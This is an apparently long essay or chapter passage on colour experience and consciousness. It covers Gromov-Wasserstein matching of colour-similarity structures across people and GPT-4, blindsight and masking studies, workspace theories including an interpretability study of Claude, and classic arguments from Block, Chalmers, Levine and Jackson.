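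On each trial, participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-step scale. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, taking 75 ratings from each. For each group, they turned the ratings into a map of the colours with up to 20 dimensions.

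They then matched the groups with a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Imagine an equal pile of sand on each of the 93 colours in the first group's space. A transport plan G specifies how much sand goes from each colour i in the first space to each colour k in the second, and every colour in the second space must end up with the same amount. If D is the table of distances in the first space and D′ the table in the second, the cost of a plan is

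cost = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² G_ik G_jl,

where the sum runs over every pair of colours i and j in the first space and every pair k and l in the second. A plan is expensive if it moves sand from two colours that are close together to two that are far apart. The formula uses only distances within each space, never a distance between one person's red and another's.

In an invented example with three colours, the first group's distances are AB = 1, BC = 3 and AC = 4, and the second group's are XY = 3, YZ = 1 and XZ = 4. Matching A with Z, B with Y and C with X makes every distance agree exactly. Matching A with X, B with Y and C with Z fits worse, because AB and XY differ by 2, as do BC and YZ. If all the distances were equal, as with Lyre's three equidistant points, the method could not choose between matchings.

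There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours one to one, far too many to try. The program instead started from random plans, improved each one step by step, and kept the plan with the smallest mismatch from 200 attempts. Kawakita and colleagues restored the labels only after this search. They then calculated the top-1 matching rate, which is how often the largest share of a colour's sand went to the same colour in the other group. The top-3 and top-5 rates are how often the correct colour was among the three or five that received the most. The researchers repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of participants.

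| Groups compared | Correlation of distances (one example) | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the program compared two groups of the same kind, it usually matched a colour with itself or a close neighbour. When it compared groups of different kinds, it did little better than chance, although the distances correlated at 0.66. The correlation is fairly high because the two spaces have similar overall shapes. But greens and reds lie close together in the colour-blind group's space and far apart in the other, which probably made the matching fail. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues found that pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly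 or not at all.

The procedure may also have contributed to the failure. The colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to +4 without a zero instead of one from 0 to 7, rated half as many pairs, and saw the discs in slightly different positions. These differences are small compared with the expected effect of red-green colour blindness, which makes people confuse reds and greens.

The success within the typical groups bears on Palmer's red-green swap. If human colour space were symmetrical between red and green, matching one group's reds with the other's greens would fit the ratings as well as matching reds with reds, and the program should often have done so. Instead, it scored far above chance in all 20 comparisons. People's ratings therefore seem to describe a space asymmetrical enough to distinguish red from green, at least when researchers collect thousands of ratings.

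Kawakita and colleagues warn that such similarity ratings can reflect concepts as well as experience, and all their participants were native English speakers. If people rate two pinks as alike partly because both are called "pink", then some of the lopsidedness could come from vocabulary, which a person with inverted colours would have learned too.

A study of children makes it less likely that colour words alone explain why people judge colours similarly. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) had children rate pairs of colours at four levels of similarity on a touch panel, with little need for language. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?*, the study used nine colours and tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. About half of the three-year-olds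 finished the task and gave reliable answers. The similarities were much the same across ages and between the two countries, even though children's use of colour words changes a great deal over these years. Judgements of some pairs shifted towards the adult pattern with age, though. Nine colours are too few to show whether the finer asymmetries also appear early.

### From similar structures to the same colours

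Kawakita and colleagues compared groups rather than individuals because no participant rated enough pairs of colours. Even groups of 64 did not give reliably good matches, and the researchers estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. They conjecture that two people whose structures do not match must have different experiences, but they accept that people whose structures match could also have different experiences. They point out that a language model's colour similarities can also be aligned with people's, and they do not conclude from this that the model sees colours.

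Hendren and colleagues go further, taking the result as evidence that colour space is largely the same across people and that the method can detect individual variations. So far the method has detected a difference only between two kinds of group. Averages over 128 people can hide differences within a group, and people with typical colour vision do differ. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?* reports the vision scientist Andreas Bartels's explanation that their brains made different calculations about the lighting. People discovered that difference by talking about what they saw, but Invert and Nonvert could not discover theirs that way.

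Hendren and colleagues expect the method to be more informative for taste and smell, where similarities are harder to guess. Few people could predict whether most drinkers would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

Press coverage went further. *New Scientist* called the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to the step from the same structure to the same experiences. His objection applies to the coverage more than to the study, since Kawakita and colleagues reject the same step. Allen also makes the point behind Lyre's elastic web, that one difference anywhere in a structure changes relations throughout it. This creates a problem for combining the study with structuralism. The typical groups' structures were similar, but the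 program matched only about half of the colours exactly. Some of the mismatch is surely noise in the ratings. But if any of it is real, and a colour is nothing but its place in the whole structure, then strictly speaking people in different groups do not see any colour exactly alike. A structuralist could avoid this conclusion by allowing colours to be the same to a degree, so that two people's reds could be very nearly the same.

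Brain recordings provide evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. In a study published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2025, Michael Bannert and Bartels scanned 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that they could predict which colour a person was seeing by comparing that person's brain activity with the other participants'. If one of the 15 had swapped responses to red and green, a program trained on the other 14 should have mistaken that person's reds for greens. But a sample of 15 would almost certainly miss a condition that affected one person in ten thousand.

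Bartels says that the findings cannot answer how it feels to see red. Identity theorists would still count them as evidence that people's reds feel alike, because they hold that the same neural state is the same experience. Palmer similarly assumes that two clones with identical nervous systems would see the same colours. He finds this plausible but sees no way to test it directly, because the clones could not compare their experiences any better than anyone else can.

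## Whether a system can have the regions without the experience

Invert and Nonvert both see something when they look at a tomato. The region account must also account for cases where a person or a machine sorts things correctly but may experience nothing. According to step 4, being in a useful region is the same as having a quale, so one clear case of the region without the experience would refute that claim.

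### Blindsight

In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues began testing a man known as D.B., who was blind in most of one half of his visual field because surgeons had removed part of his primary visual cortex (V1) on the opposite side. When the researchers flashed a light in the blind area and told him to point to it anyway, he pointed fairly accurately, though he insisted he had seen nothing. If the shapes were large enough, he could also tell a vertical line from a horizontal one and an X from an O, but he thought he was guessing. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight.

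In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked another patient, G.Y., to bet money on his guesses about the blind half of his visual field. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the higher of two bets on only about half of his correct guesses. Anyone who knew they had seen the target would have won more. In another test he had to name a place where the target had not appeared. He managed this in the sighted half of his field, but in the blind half he tended to name the place where it had appeared.

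A defender of the region account can reply that these patients' states are not much use to them. A thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind field unless someone tells him to guess. Ned Block therefore imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is an X on the left comes to him, and he acts on it without seeing the X. Nobody has found such a patient. Even if one existed, he would still lack most of the regions that a sighted person has, because his hunches would give him only a few facts, while sight makes thousands of fine distinctions at once.

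Researchers also disagree about whether real blindsight patients see nothing. Suppose an empty display produces an average signal of 0 in the visual system and a faint target an average of 1, with random variation of standard deviation 1 around both. Someone asked which of two displays contained the target will be right 76% of the time if they pick the one with the stronger signal. If the same person says "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds 2.5, they will say so for only 7% of the targets. They would look like a blindsight patient, but they would differ from other people only in being unusually cautious about saying they saw something.

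In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether caution about reporting sight explains blindsight. They calculated a patient's sensitivity separately from his caution, and found that he was more sensitive when he chose between two displays than when he said whether a target was present. People with normal sight showed no such difference, so caution is not the whole explanation. But in 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues let a patient rate how clear each experience was, instead of answering yes or no, and found that accuracy rose with the ratings. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, which patients hesitate to call seeing.

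Blindsight is weaker evidence against step 4 than it first appears, because the patients may still have some visual experience, and the damage that removed most of it also removed much of the processing that would have sorted their signals into regions.

### Masked colours

People with undamaged brains also respond to things they say they did not see. If a second image follows the first quickly enough, it masks the first, and people report seeing only the second. According to Rosenthal, people guess the colours of masked stimuli correctly more than 80% of the time.

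Rosenthal considers a 2014 experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues the most decisive. They flashed a coloured patch that people could not see, followed by a visible mask under different lighting. In some trials the patch and the mask had the same surface colour, like two objects covered in the same paint but lit by different lamps. In others they sent the same light to the eye, although their surface colours differed. The unseen patch influenced responses to the mask when the surface colours matched, but not when only the light matched.

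The visual system corrected for the lighting and treated the unseen patch like other surfaces of its colour, just as the toy eye grouped the sunlit fruit with the shaded fruit. People still reported no experience of the patch. Rosenthal concludes that it caused an unconscious state with a colour quality. If a quale is a felt quality, this state was in the right region but was not a quale.

Some researchers doubt that masked stimuli go unseen. Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau (2015) showed people pairs of displays, asked them to judge the tilt of a masked pattern in each, and then asked which judgement they trusted more. Participants weren't told that one display in each pair contained no pattern. If people could perceive unconsciously, they should sometimes have judged the tilt correctly without knowing which judgement to trust. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. Their experiment tested deliberate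 judgements, though, not the kind of automatic influence that Norman and colleagues measured.

Rosenthal also cites an experiment by John Grimes, who changed pictures while people's eyes were jumping between points. When a prominent item in the middle changed from green to red, 18% of people did not notice. Rosenthal thinks they had a red state but were aware of themselves as seeing green. One could object that they saw red afterwards and only failed to compare it with what they had seen before. Rosenthal answers that in a later replication, people who missed a change often remained aware of the old picture.

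If masked colours do go unseen, a defender of the region account can follow Rosenthal and say that regions give states their qualities whether or not anyone feels them. The account then explains only which quality a state has. Alternatively, the defender can say that being in a region amounts to having a quale only if the state meets some further condition. Both options require an explanation of why some states are felt and others are not.

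### Colours and workspaces in language models

A masked patch causes an unfelt state in a person who has many felt ones, but a language model, a program trained to continue text, might have the right structure and no felt states at all.

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the 93 colours from their study of people as hex codes (#FF0000 is red) and asked it to rate the difference between each pair from 0 to 7. They averaged five ratings per pair and matched the model's colours with people's by the same method, which ignores the colours' labels. The method matched GPT-4's colours to the same colours in the typical participants' average 91.4% of the time. The rate was 11.8% for the older GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for the CIELAB formula, against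 1.1% for guessing. CIELAB's rate was low even though its distances correlated with people's at 0.71, not far below GPT-4's 0.77.

GPT-4's answers matched the average of all 426 typical participants better than the two groups of 128 people matched each other, probably because the larger average contains less noise. But GPT-4 may have reproduced the structure in people's answers by predicting what they would say, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing and the prompt mentioned people describing colours. Kawakita and colleagues had only the model's answers, and they left open whether it represents colours internally as people do.

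Text alone did not give GPT-3.5 everything that people know about colour. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study in which men with typical colour vision, colour-blind men and the model chose colours for words. All three tended to choose blue for "math". For the colour least like "math", people most often chose pink and the model purple. The two groups of men agreed with each other more than with the model. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025 and had never processed an image, so the study is poor evidence about newer models.

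*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something like a global workspace. On the workspace theory, information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction of change in an internal state that would, on average over a thousand texts, most increase the chance of the model producing that word at some point. They call these directions the J-space. With a Spanish passage as input, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

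In another experiment, the model read a description that implied France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept of France from the earlier part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. G.Y. had the same kind of trouble with targets in his blind field.

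Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two developers of global workspace theory see many parallels between the model's workspace and the human one, but note that the model has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and little of the self-sustaining activity that loops in the brain produce. They hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, and expect the hard problem to dissipate. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues take the results as evidence of access consciousness but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. They suggest that having a concept in the J-space might be more like thinking of it than perceiving it. If so,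 the concept "red" could be in a model's workspace without anything looking red to the model.

### What else a region might need

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that every experience must have content with the kind of structure that could give it a distinctive quality, and that other systems in the brain must have access to that content. A state that meets only one of these conditions is unconscious, so an AI system could have access to its own states without being conscious. On this proposal, the region account describes the structure, and a masked colour is not felt because it has the structure but other systems lack access to it.

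Theories of consciousness disagree about what has to happen to a structured state. Fleming and Shea compare three families of theory.

Local theories hold that activity in the sensory areas is enough for experience. In one version, the activity has to be recurrent, meaning that later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This could explain why people don't experience a masked colour, if the mask interrupts the returning signals.

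Workspace theories hold that the brain must broadcast information widely for it to be consciously experienced. Dehaene and Naccache describe a sudden "ignition" about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, when activity in the prefrontal cortex and many other areas becomes strong and sustains itself. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness sometimes triggers this activity and sometimes fades, with few intermediate responses. Lau objects that people can hold a friend's face in mind, and use the information freely, without anything like the experience of seeing it.

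In higher-order theories, a sensory state is conscious only if the brain represents or monitors it. In Rosenthal's version, the person must be aware of being in that state.

Workspace and higher-order theories each have "full-content" and "lean" versions. On a full-content version, a state of seeing red becomes conscious only if a further state represents the red again. On a lean version, the further process allows the sensory state to become conscious but doesn't represent the red again.

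| Theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Does another state repeat the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Local recurrence | Signals returning to earlier sensory areas | No |
| Full-content workspace (Dehaene) | Broadcast of a code that carries the whole content | Yes |
| Lean workspace ("global playground") | Many areas sharing the state for several hundred milliseconds | No |
| Full-content higher-order (Rosenthal) | A thought that places the state in its quality space | Yes |
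| Lean higher-order ("higher-order state space") | A signal that rates the state as reliable enough | No |
| Perceptual reality monitoring (Lau) | A mechanism that classes the state as a sign of something outside | Partly, through an index |

Researchers could tell these theories apart by interfering with the brain. If a full-content theory is right, a similarity between two sensory states affects experience only if the further states preserve it, though it may still affect behaviour. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex, for example with magnetic pulses, might therefore change which colours look alike. If a local or lean theory is right, which colours look alike depends on the sensory areas. Lean higher-order theories also imply that two features, each too noisy to become conscious alone, might become conscious together if the noise moves both in the same direction, because the relation between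 them stays stable.

The evidence so far is indirect. While someone keeps looking at a picture, overall activity in visual areas drops quickly, but the patterns for different pictures keep the same relations to one another. In the prefrontal cortex, information about the picture is strongest just after it appears, and the code stretches differences in features the current task needs and compresses differences in those it doesn't. This suggests that how things look depends more on the sensory areas than on the prefrontal cortex. However, people's similarity judgements also change with attention and the task, so differences in experience may stretch a little too.

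Experiments in which people don't have to report what they see count against purely local theories. Mudrik and colleagues note that prefrontal activity drops substantially in these experiments, which suggests that much of it normally comes from reporting, but most of the studies still find some prefrontal activity that tracks what people see.

### Carrying the whole space along

Full-content theories face a problem if each experience depends on the whole quality space, as the whole-structure view holds. The 93 colours in Kawakita and colleagues' study have 4,278 distances between them. If all of these contribute to how red looks, a broadcast or thought that repeats the full content of seeing red has to include all of them each time. Dehaene and Naccache mention that most estimates put the capacity of human working memory at only three or four items. Lean and local theories do not have this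 problem, because the connections within the sensory areas already contain the whole space and nothing has to copy it.

Rosenthal avoids the difficulty by holding that people compare only the qualities they have at the same time. A test would therefore first have to show that the whole-structure view is true. Fleming and Shea suggest altering the network that holds the space, then using light-sensitive proteins to switch on exactly the pattern of neurons that was active before. If the experience differs although the pattern is the same, the rest of the space must contribute to it. The pattern has to stay the same because a different pattern would change the experience on any theory. They compare altering the network without changing the pattern to cutting a piece out of a paper map, which leaves the remaining marks where they were, and altering both to cutting a piece out of a rubber sheet,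 which moves them.

The closest existing experiment is by Song and colleagues (2017), who trained people in a way meant to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field. The training also changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. This could be a case of the rubber sheet, though, because the new connections may have changed the patterns that the untrained points produce.

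Lau and colleagues propose that memory holds the space, with a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex storing something like an address for each group of sensory neurons. The groups that respond to scarlet and crimson overlap, while those for scarlet and blue hardly do, so similar colours have similar addresses. The brain learns these relations much as it learns a skill, so someone who sees scarlet does not have to think of crimson or blue to know how it compares with them. The proposal depends on sensory codes that change smoothly from one colour to the next. Mantis shrimps seem to code colours as separate categories, so for them red might be no more like purple than like green.

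When people imagined moving through a space of mixtures of two smells, their medial prefrontal cortex showed a grid-like pattern of activity similar to the one rats use to keep track of their location. Fleming and Shea warn that such patterns may reflect the task of navigating and not how the smells are experienced. They also think Lau's theory has more trouble with the whole-structure view than lean theories do, because in his theory the relations among the addresses have to reproduce the whole space.

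### A nation organised like a brain

Even if experiments settled which of these theories correctly separates conscious from unconscious states in people, it would still be uncertain whether anything else that met the theory's condition was conscious. Butlin and colleagues point out in their commentary that these theories come from comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans, so they can miss anything that both kinds of state share, such as living cells or a body to keep alive.

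In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block supposed that one could write the functional organisation of a mind as a table that lists an output and a next state for each combination of state and input. He then imagined that the government of China gave each of its billion citizens a radio and one entry in the table. Satellites display the current state for everyone to see. When the display shows the state in a citizen's entry and the radio reports the matching input, that citizen sends the output to an artificial body and changes the display to the next state. For an hour, the nation and the body together have the functional organisation of a human mind.

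If functionalism is true, then when the body touches a hot pan, the nation controlling it feels pain, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block thought there was at least a strong initial reason to doubt that the nation feels pain, and therefore a reason to doubt functionalism. His argument raises the question of whether a system can have the regions without the experience.

The nation could meet the theoretical conditions in the last few pages. Its satellites broadcast a state to every citizen, and the table could include entries for monitoring other states. The nation could also have useful regions, if its body picked ripe fruit in both sun and shade. Someone who doubts that the nation feels anything should therefore also doubt that regions plus broadcast or monitoring are enough for experience. To avoid having the same doubt about brains, they would have to say what brains have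 that the nation lacks.

One of several functionalist replies is that the nation would be too slow. If it worked a thousand times more slowly than a brain, that hour would take about six weeks, and its body would leave its hand on the hot pan for minutes. Its states would then not play the roles that ours do, but this reply doesn't exclude a nation that worked fast enough. Another proposal is that a system with experiences can't have parts that have experiences of their own. Block replied by imagining tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. If these ships gradually replaced the ordinary matter in someone's body, it is hard to see why that person would stop having experiences.

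The best reply is that our intuitions about the nation are unreliable. A person small enough to walk among neurons would see cells exchanging chemicals and find it just as hard to believe that they added up to a toothache. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we have no such reason to believe that the nation does. This leaves the question open, because lacking a reason to believe that the nation has experiences is not a reason to deny it.

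### Replacing neurons with chips

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argued that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. Fine-grained here means detailed enough to determine behaviour, for example by specifying how each neuron's activity depends on that of the others. If he is right, a duplicate of a brain at that level of detail would have experiences whatever it was made of.

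1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person, with the same fine-grained organisation, could have no experience.
2. Turn the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The organisation, and so the behaviour, stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere between the person and the duplicate, experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
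4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron out of about 86 billion takes someone from a full range of experience to none. Nothing else in nature gives us reason to expect such a jump.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences, perhaps a dull pink where he used to have a bright red. But Joe still says, and by every functional test believes, that he sees bright red.
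6. Joe is rational and attentive, and nothing has gone wrong with how he works, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. This is very implausible, so the duplicate probably has experiences after all.

Sudden transitions in the brain, such as ignition, don't undermine step 4, because ignition changes how a brain functions and replacing a neuron with an equivalent chip does not.

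Critics of step 6 can point to people who are wrong about their experiences, such as those who lose their sight through brain damage and deny that they are blind. Chalmers replies that these people have a fault in how they form beliefs, and Joe does not. But Grimes's participants were healthy and, on Rosenthal's interpretation, were still wrong about the state they were in. However, Rosenthal thinks that what an experience is like depends on what the person is aware of, so on his view Joe would still experience bright red.

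Another objection is that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Butlin and colleagues mention the view that the functions that matter for experience in animals are too detailed for current computers to reproduce. If so, the argument doesn't apply to present-day chips, though it still applies to any replacement that could reproduce those functions.

Chalmers uses a similar argument against inverted qualia, in which the duplicate sees blue where the person sees red.

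1. Suppose that the duplicate's experience would differ in this way.
2. Then somewhere in the series there are two systems that have noticeably different experiences although no more than a tenth of the brain differs between them.
3. Take one of these systems and install the other's version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch that puts either one in control.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance" back and forth.
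5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person does not notice, even while staring at a tomato and waiting for it to change colour.
6. It is very implausible that such large changes could go unnoticed, so the duplicate's experience probably does not differ.

People can miss large changes, as Grimes found, but the pictures in that experiment changed while people's eyes were moving, and nobody told them which item to watch. The more serious objection is that noticing is itself functional. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present colour with a memory of the earlier one and form a belief about the difference. Anyone who thinks that experience could vary independently of function should therefore expect the change to go unnoticed. Chalmers's argument works only for people who already think that experience and judgement closely match in a healthy mind, as most people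 do.

The two arguments give the region account only limited support, because they concern systems that share an organisation down to the level of neurons, which is much more than a shared arrangement of colours. GPT-4 could match human colour similarities perfectly without sharing that organisation, so the arguments don't imply that it sees red. Anyone who claims that regions and a workspace are enough for experience needs a further argument that the finer details don't matter.

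The arguments are also about what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers accepts that a duplicate without experience, which philosophers call a zombie, is conceivable, and argues only that the laws of nature rule it out. If he is correct, the right functional organisation always comes with experience, in silicon as well as in neurons. But the connection may be a basic law that nothing about the organisation explains, so someone could be sure that a silicon duplicate of a person sees red and still not know why either of them sees anything.

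## The argument that structure and function leave experience unexplained

Chalmers proposes a basic law connecting organisation and experience because he thinks no account of the mechanisms could explain the connection. Chalmers gave his reasons in 1995 and condensed them into a short argument in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002):

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
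2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. Therefore, no physical account can explain consciousness.

"Structure" here means how things are arranged, and "function" means any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not anything evolved to play it. The conclusion is only about explanation, so to show that consciousness is not physical, Chalmers needs the further premise that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical. An identity theorist could accept all three lines of the argument and reject that premise.

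### Testing the premises on the region account

Physicists describe an electron by its position, its motion, and properties such as mass and charge. They describe those properties by their effects. Mass, for example, is a tendency to resist acceleration. We can deduce a great deal from such descriptions, including why diamonds are hard and how hearts pump blood, but these are also facts about how things are arranged and what they do. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and laws, but not a different kind of fact. Chalmers concludes that we can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics from descriptions of this kind.

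The first three steps of the region account fit this premise, because the toy eye's division, the region it produces and the offspring it helps an animal leave are all matters of position, cause and effect.

A defender might answer that states in a representation space represent things such as ripe fruit. If representing a fruit as red is the same as experiencing it as red, then explaining representation would explain experience. Chalmers replies that "represent" has two senses. In the functional sense, a system represents red if it responds to red things in suitable ways. The region account explains that, but a simple camera can do it too. In the phenomenal sense, a system represents red only if it experiences red, so the region account must explain experience before it can explain this kind of representation.

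The second premise, that explaining structure and function is not enough, rests on a question that seems to stay open. Why does a certain pattern in V4 come with an experience of red? If the answer is that the pattern lies in the red region, we can still ask why being in that region comes with an experience. A similar question arises if we add that the brain broadcasts the state widely. Chalmers objected to workspace theory in 1995 by asking why wide availability should give rise to experience.

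Dennett compares people who ask this to the vitalists, who believed that living things contain a special life force. A vitalist might have insisted that biologists could explain growth, reproduction and metabolism and still leave out life itself. Chalmers answers that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform these functions at all. The philosopher C. D. Broad, for example, was a vitalist, but held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways. Once biologists found mechanisms that could perform these functions, nothing was left for a vital force to explain. Experience differs because it is one of the things we are trying to explain, not a hypothesis introduced to explain behaviour.

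Chalmers admits that the dispute usually comes down to the intuition that there is something to explain beyond the functions. He thinks this intuition rests on a kind of observation that each of us makes in our own case, not on an argument. Illusionists, who think the intuition is mistaken, have to explain why so many people share it.

### Where Chalmers agrees with the region account

Chalmers accepts that experience varies with processing. His principle of structural coherence holds that the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of the information available to that person for report and for controlling behaviour. For example, the colours we experience vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Similarly, a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. Working out which differences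 a bat's brain makes available for controlling its behaviour would therefore teach scientists something about the structure of the bat's experience.

Chalmers uses the principle to explain the structure of colour experience indirectly. Neural processing explains the structure of the available information, and that structure matches the structure of experience, so neural processing explains the structure of experience too. He can therefore agree with a defender of the region account that the fruit in the sun and the fruit in the shade look alike in colour because the visual system gives them the same value. He says that work on colour by Clark and Hardin explains the structure of experience in this way, but he calls the strategy "plausible but limited" because it takes the existence of experience for granted.

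Both sides can therefore agree on much of the which-question, such as why scarlet looks more like orange than like blue. They disagree about whether such relations are all there is to the look of scarlet. Chalmers thinks the relations leave out the intrinsic nature of the sensation, because we can make sense of an inverted spectrum, in which colour experiences are swapped but all the relations between them stay the same. Human colour space may be too asymmetrical for an undetectable swap, but Chalmers's argument requires only that such a swap be conceivable.

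They also disagree about why the structures match. The region account says they are one structure, while Chalmers thinks they are two structures connected by a basic law. In his speculative version of this law, the same space of information states appears both in the brain's processing and in experience, because information has a physical aspect and a phenomenal one. He leaves open whether all information has a phenomenal aspect. If it does, even a thermostat might have a very simple experience. The same question arises for the region account unless it adds a further condition, since a thermostat treats a range of temperatures alike.

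### Why water boils and why a burn hurts

If Chalmers is right, an explanation of experience would differ from successful explanations elsewhere in science. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine compares explaining experience with explaining boiling.

The molecules in a pan of water move at different speeds, and some near the surface move fast enough to escape the attraction of the others. The escaping molecules exert a pressure, which rises as the water gets hotter. When this pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form in the liquid and burst at the surface. At sea level this happens at 100 °C. Levine claims that someone who knew this explanation in enough detail could not conceive of H₂O failing to boil at that temperature, provided the rest of chemistry stayed the same, so nothing about why water boils is left unexplained.

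We can tell a similar story about a burn, from the receptors in the skin, through the region that the signals reach, to the hand pulled away. But however much detail we add, it still seems coherent to imagine all of this without the person feeling anything. Levine thinks this shows that the story has not explained the feeling. If it had, we would understand what about the region makes the state felt, and we could no longer imagine the region without the feeling.

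Levine traces the difference to our concepts. To explain water, we first work out what the ordinary concept picks out, roughly the stuff that fills lakes, freezes in the cold and boils when heated. Chemists then find what plays that role. But we seem to pick out the hurt of a burn by how it feels. If our concept of pain were instead just the concept of a state that injury causes and that makes people wince, a neuroscientist could explain pain in the same way.

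Levine needs a theory of concepts to support this, and admits that he doesn't have one. If every belief about water were part of the concept of water, discovering that water is H₂O would change the concept, and chemists would no longer be explaining what they set out to explain. But nobody has found a good way to say which beliefs belong to the concept. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that we can deduce the facts about water from physics by reasoning alone.

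Even so, Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, points out a difference between water and pain that does not depend on how this dispute ends. Once we know what H₂O does, it makes no sense to suppose that water is a separate thing that merely accompanies it, but the idea that pain merely accompanies a brain state makes sense even if it is false.

Levine first presented the gap only as a limit on our understanding. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, his later work has moved toward strong emergentism, the view that experience is a basic feature that arises from physical systems but cannot be reduced to them.

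### A scientist who knows every coordinate

Frank Jackson's argument about Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, starts from what a person could know:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. She does not know all the facts about colour vision, because she does not know what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore, some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

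The story has a partial real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, a Norwegian sensory biologist who worked on the physiology of colour vision although he had no cones for seeing colour.

Chalmers argues that Mary could learn a full table of colour relations and still not know what seeing a rose is like. The same argument applies to the region account. Even if she knew every coordinate in colour space, where each region begins and ends, and how each one helped our ancestors survive, it seems she still would not know what scarlet looks like.

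Suppose she leaves the room and someone hands her a single red card. She probably cannot tell from its look alone whether it is red or green. But given 93 cards of different colours, she can judge how similar they are and look for the matching that best fits her table, as Kawakita and colleagues' program did with two groups of people. If colour space is lopsided enough, she can work out which card is red. She can use her coordinates to identify her experiences once she has them, but she did not learn from the coordinates beforehand what those experiences would be like.

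David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities when she leaves, but learns no new fact. Someone can know all the physics of cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle. Similarly, Mary can calculate how far red is from orange, but she can't recognise red at a glance or picture a red wall with her eyes shut. These abilities come from seeing colours, not from information, so she could lack them and still know every fact. The reply fits the region account, because Mary's own visual system has to enter the region before she can remember being in it, and reading about the region does not put it there.

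But someone can know what a colour is like without having these abilities. While Mary looks at a particular shade of scarlet, she knows what it is like, but people's memory for colours is so coarse that a few minutes later she may be unable to tell it from similar shades or imagine it exactly. A defender of the ability view could reply that the relevant ability is to attend to the shade while it is in view. It is harder for the defender to explain how Mary can reason with what she has learned. She might think, "If this is what other people see when they look at tomatoes, I understand why they put red on warning signs." The part after "if" is either true or false, which an ability cannot be.

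Another reply accepts that Mary learns something true. Terence Horgan, whom Levine quotes with approval, points out that "physical information" can mean information expressed in the vocabulary of physics or information about physical things. Mary has all the information of the first kind, but when she sees red, she may learn about a physical state she already knew in another way.

### From conceivable to possible

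In the strict sense, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. When it looks at a tomato, its brain enters the same region as the person's brain, and it says "what a lovely red". Chalmers argues:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
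4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

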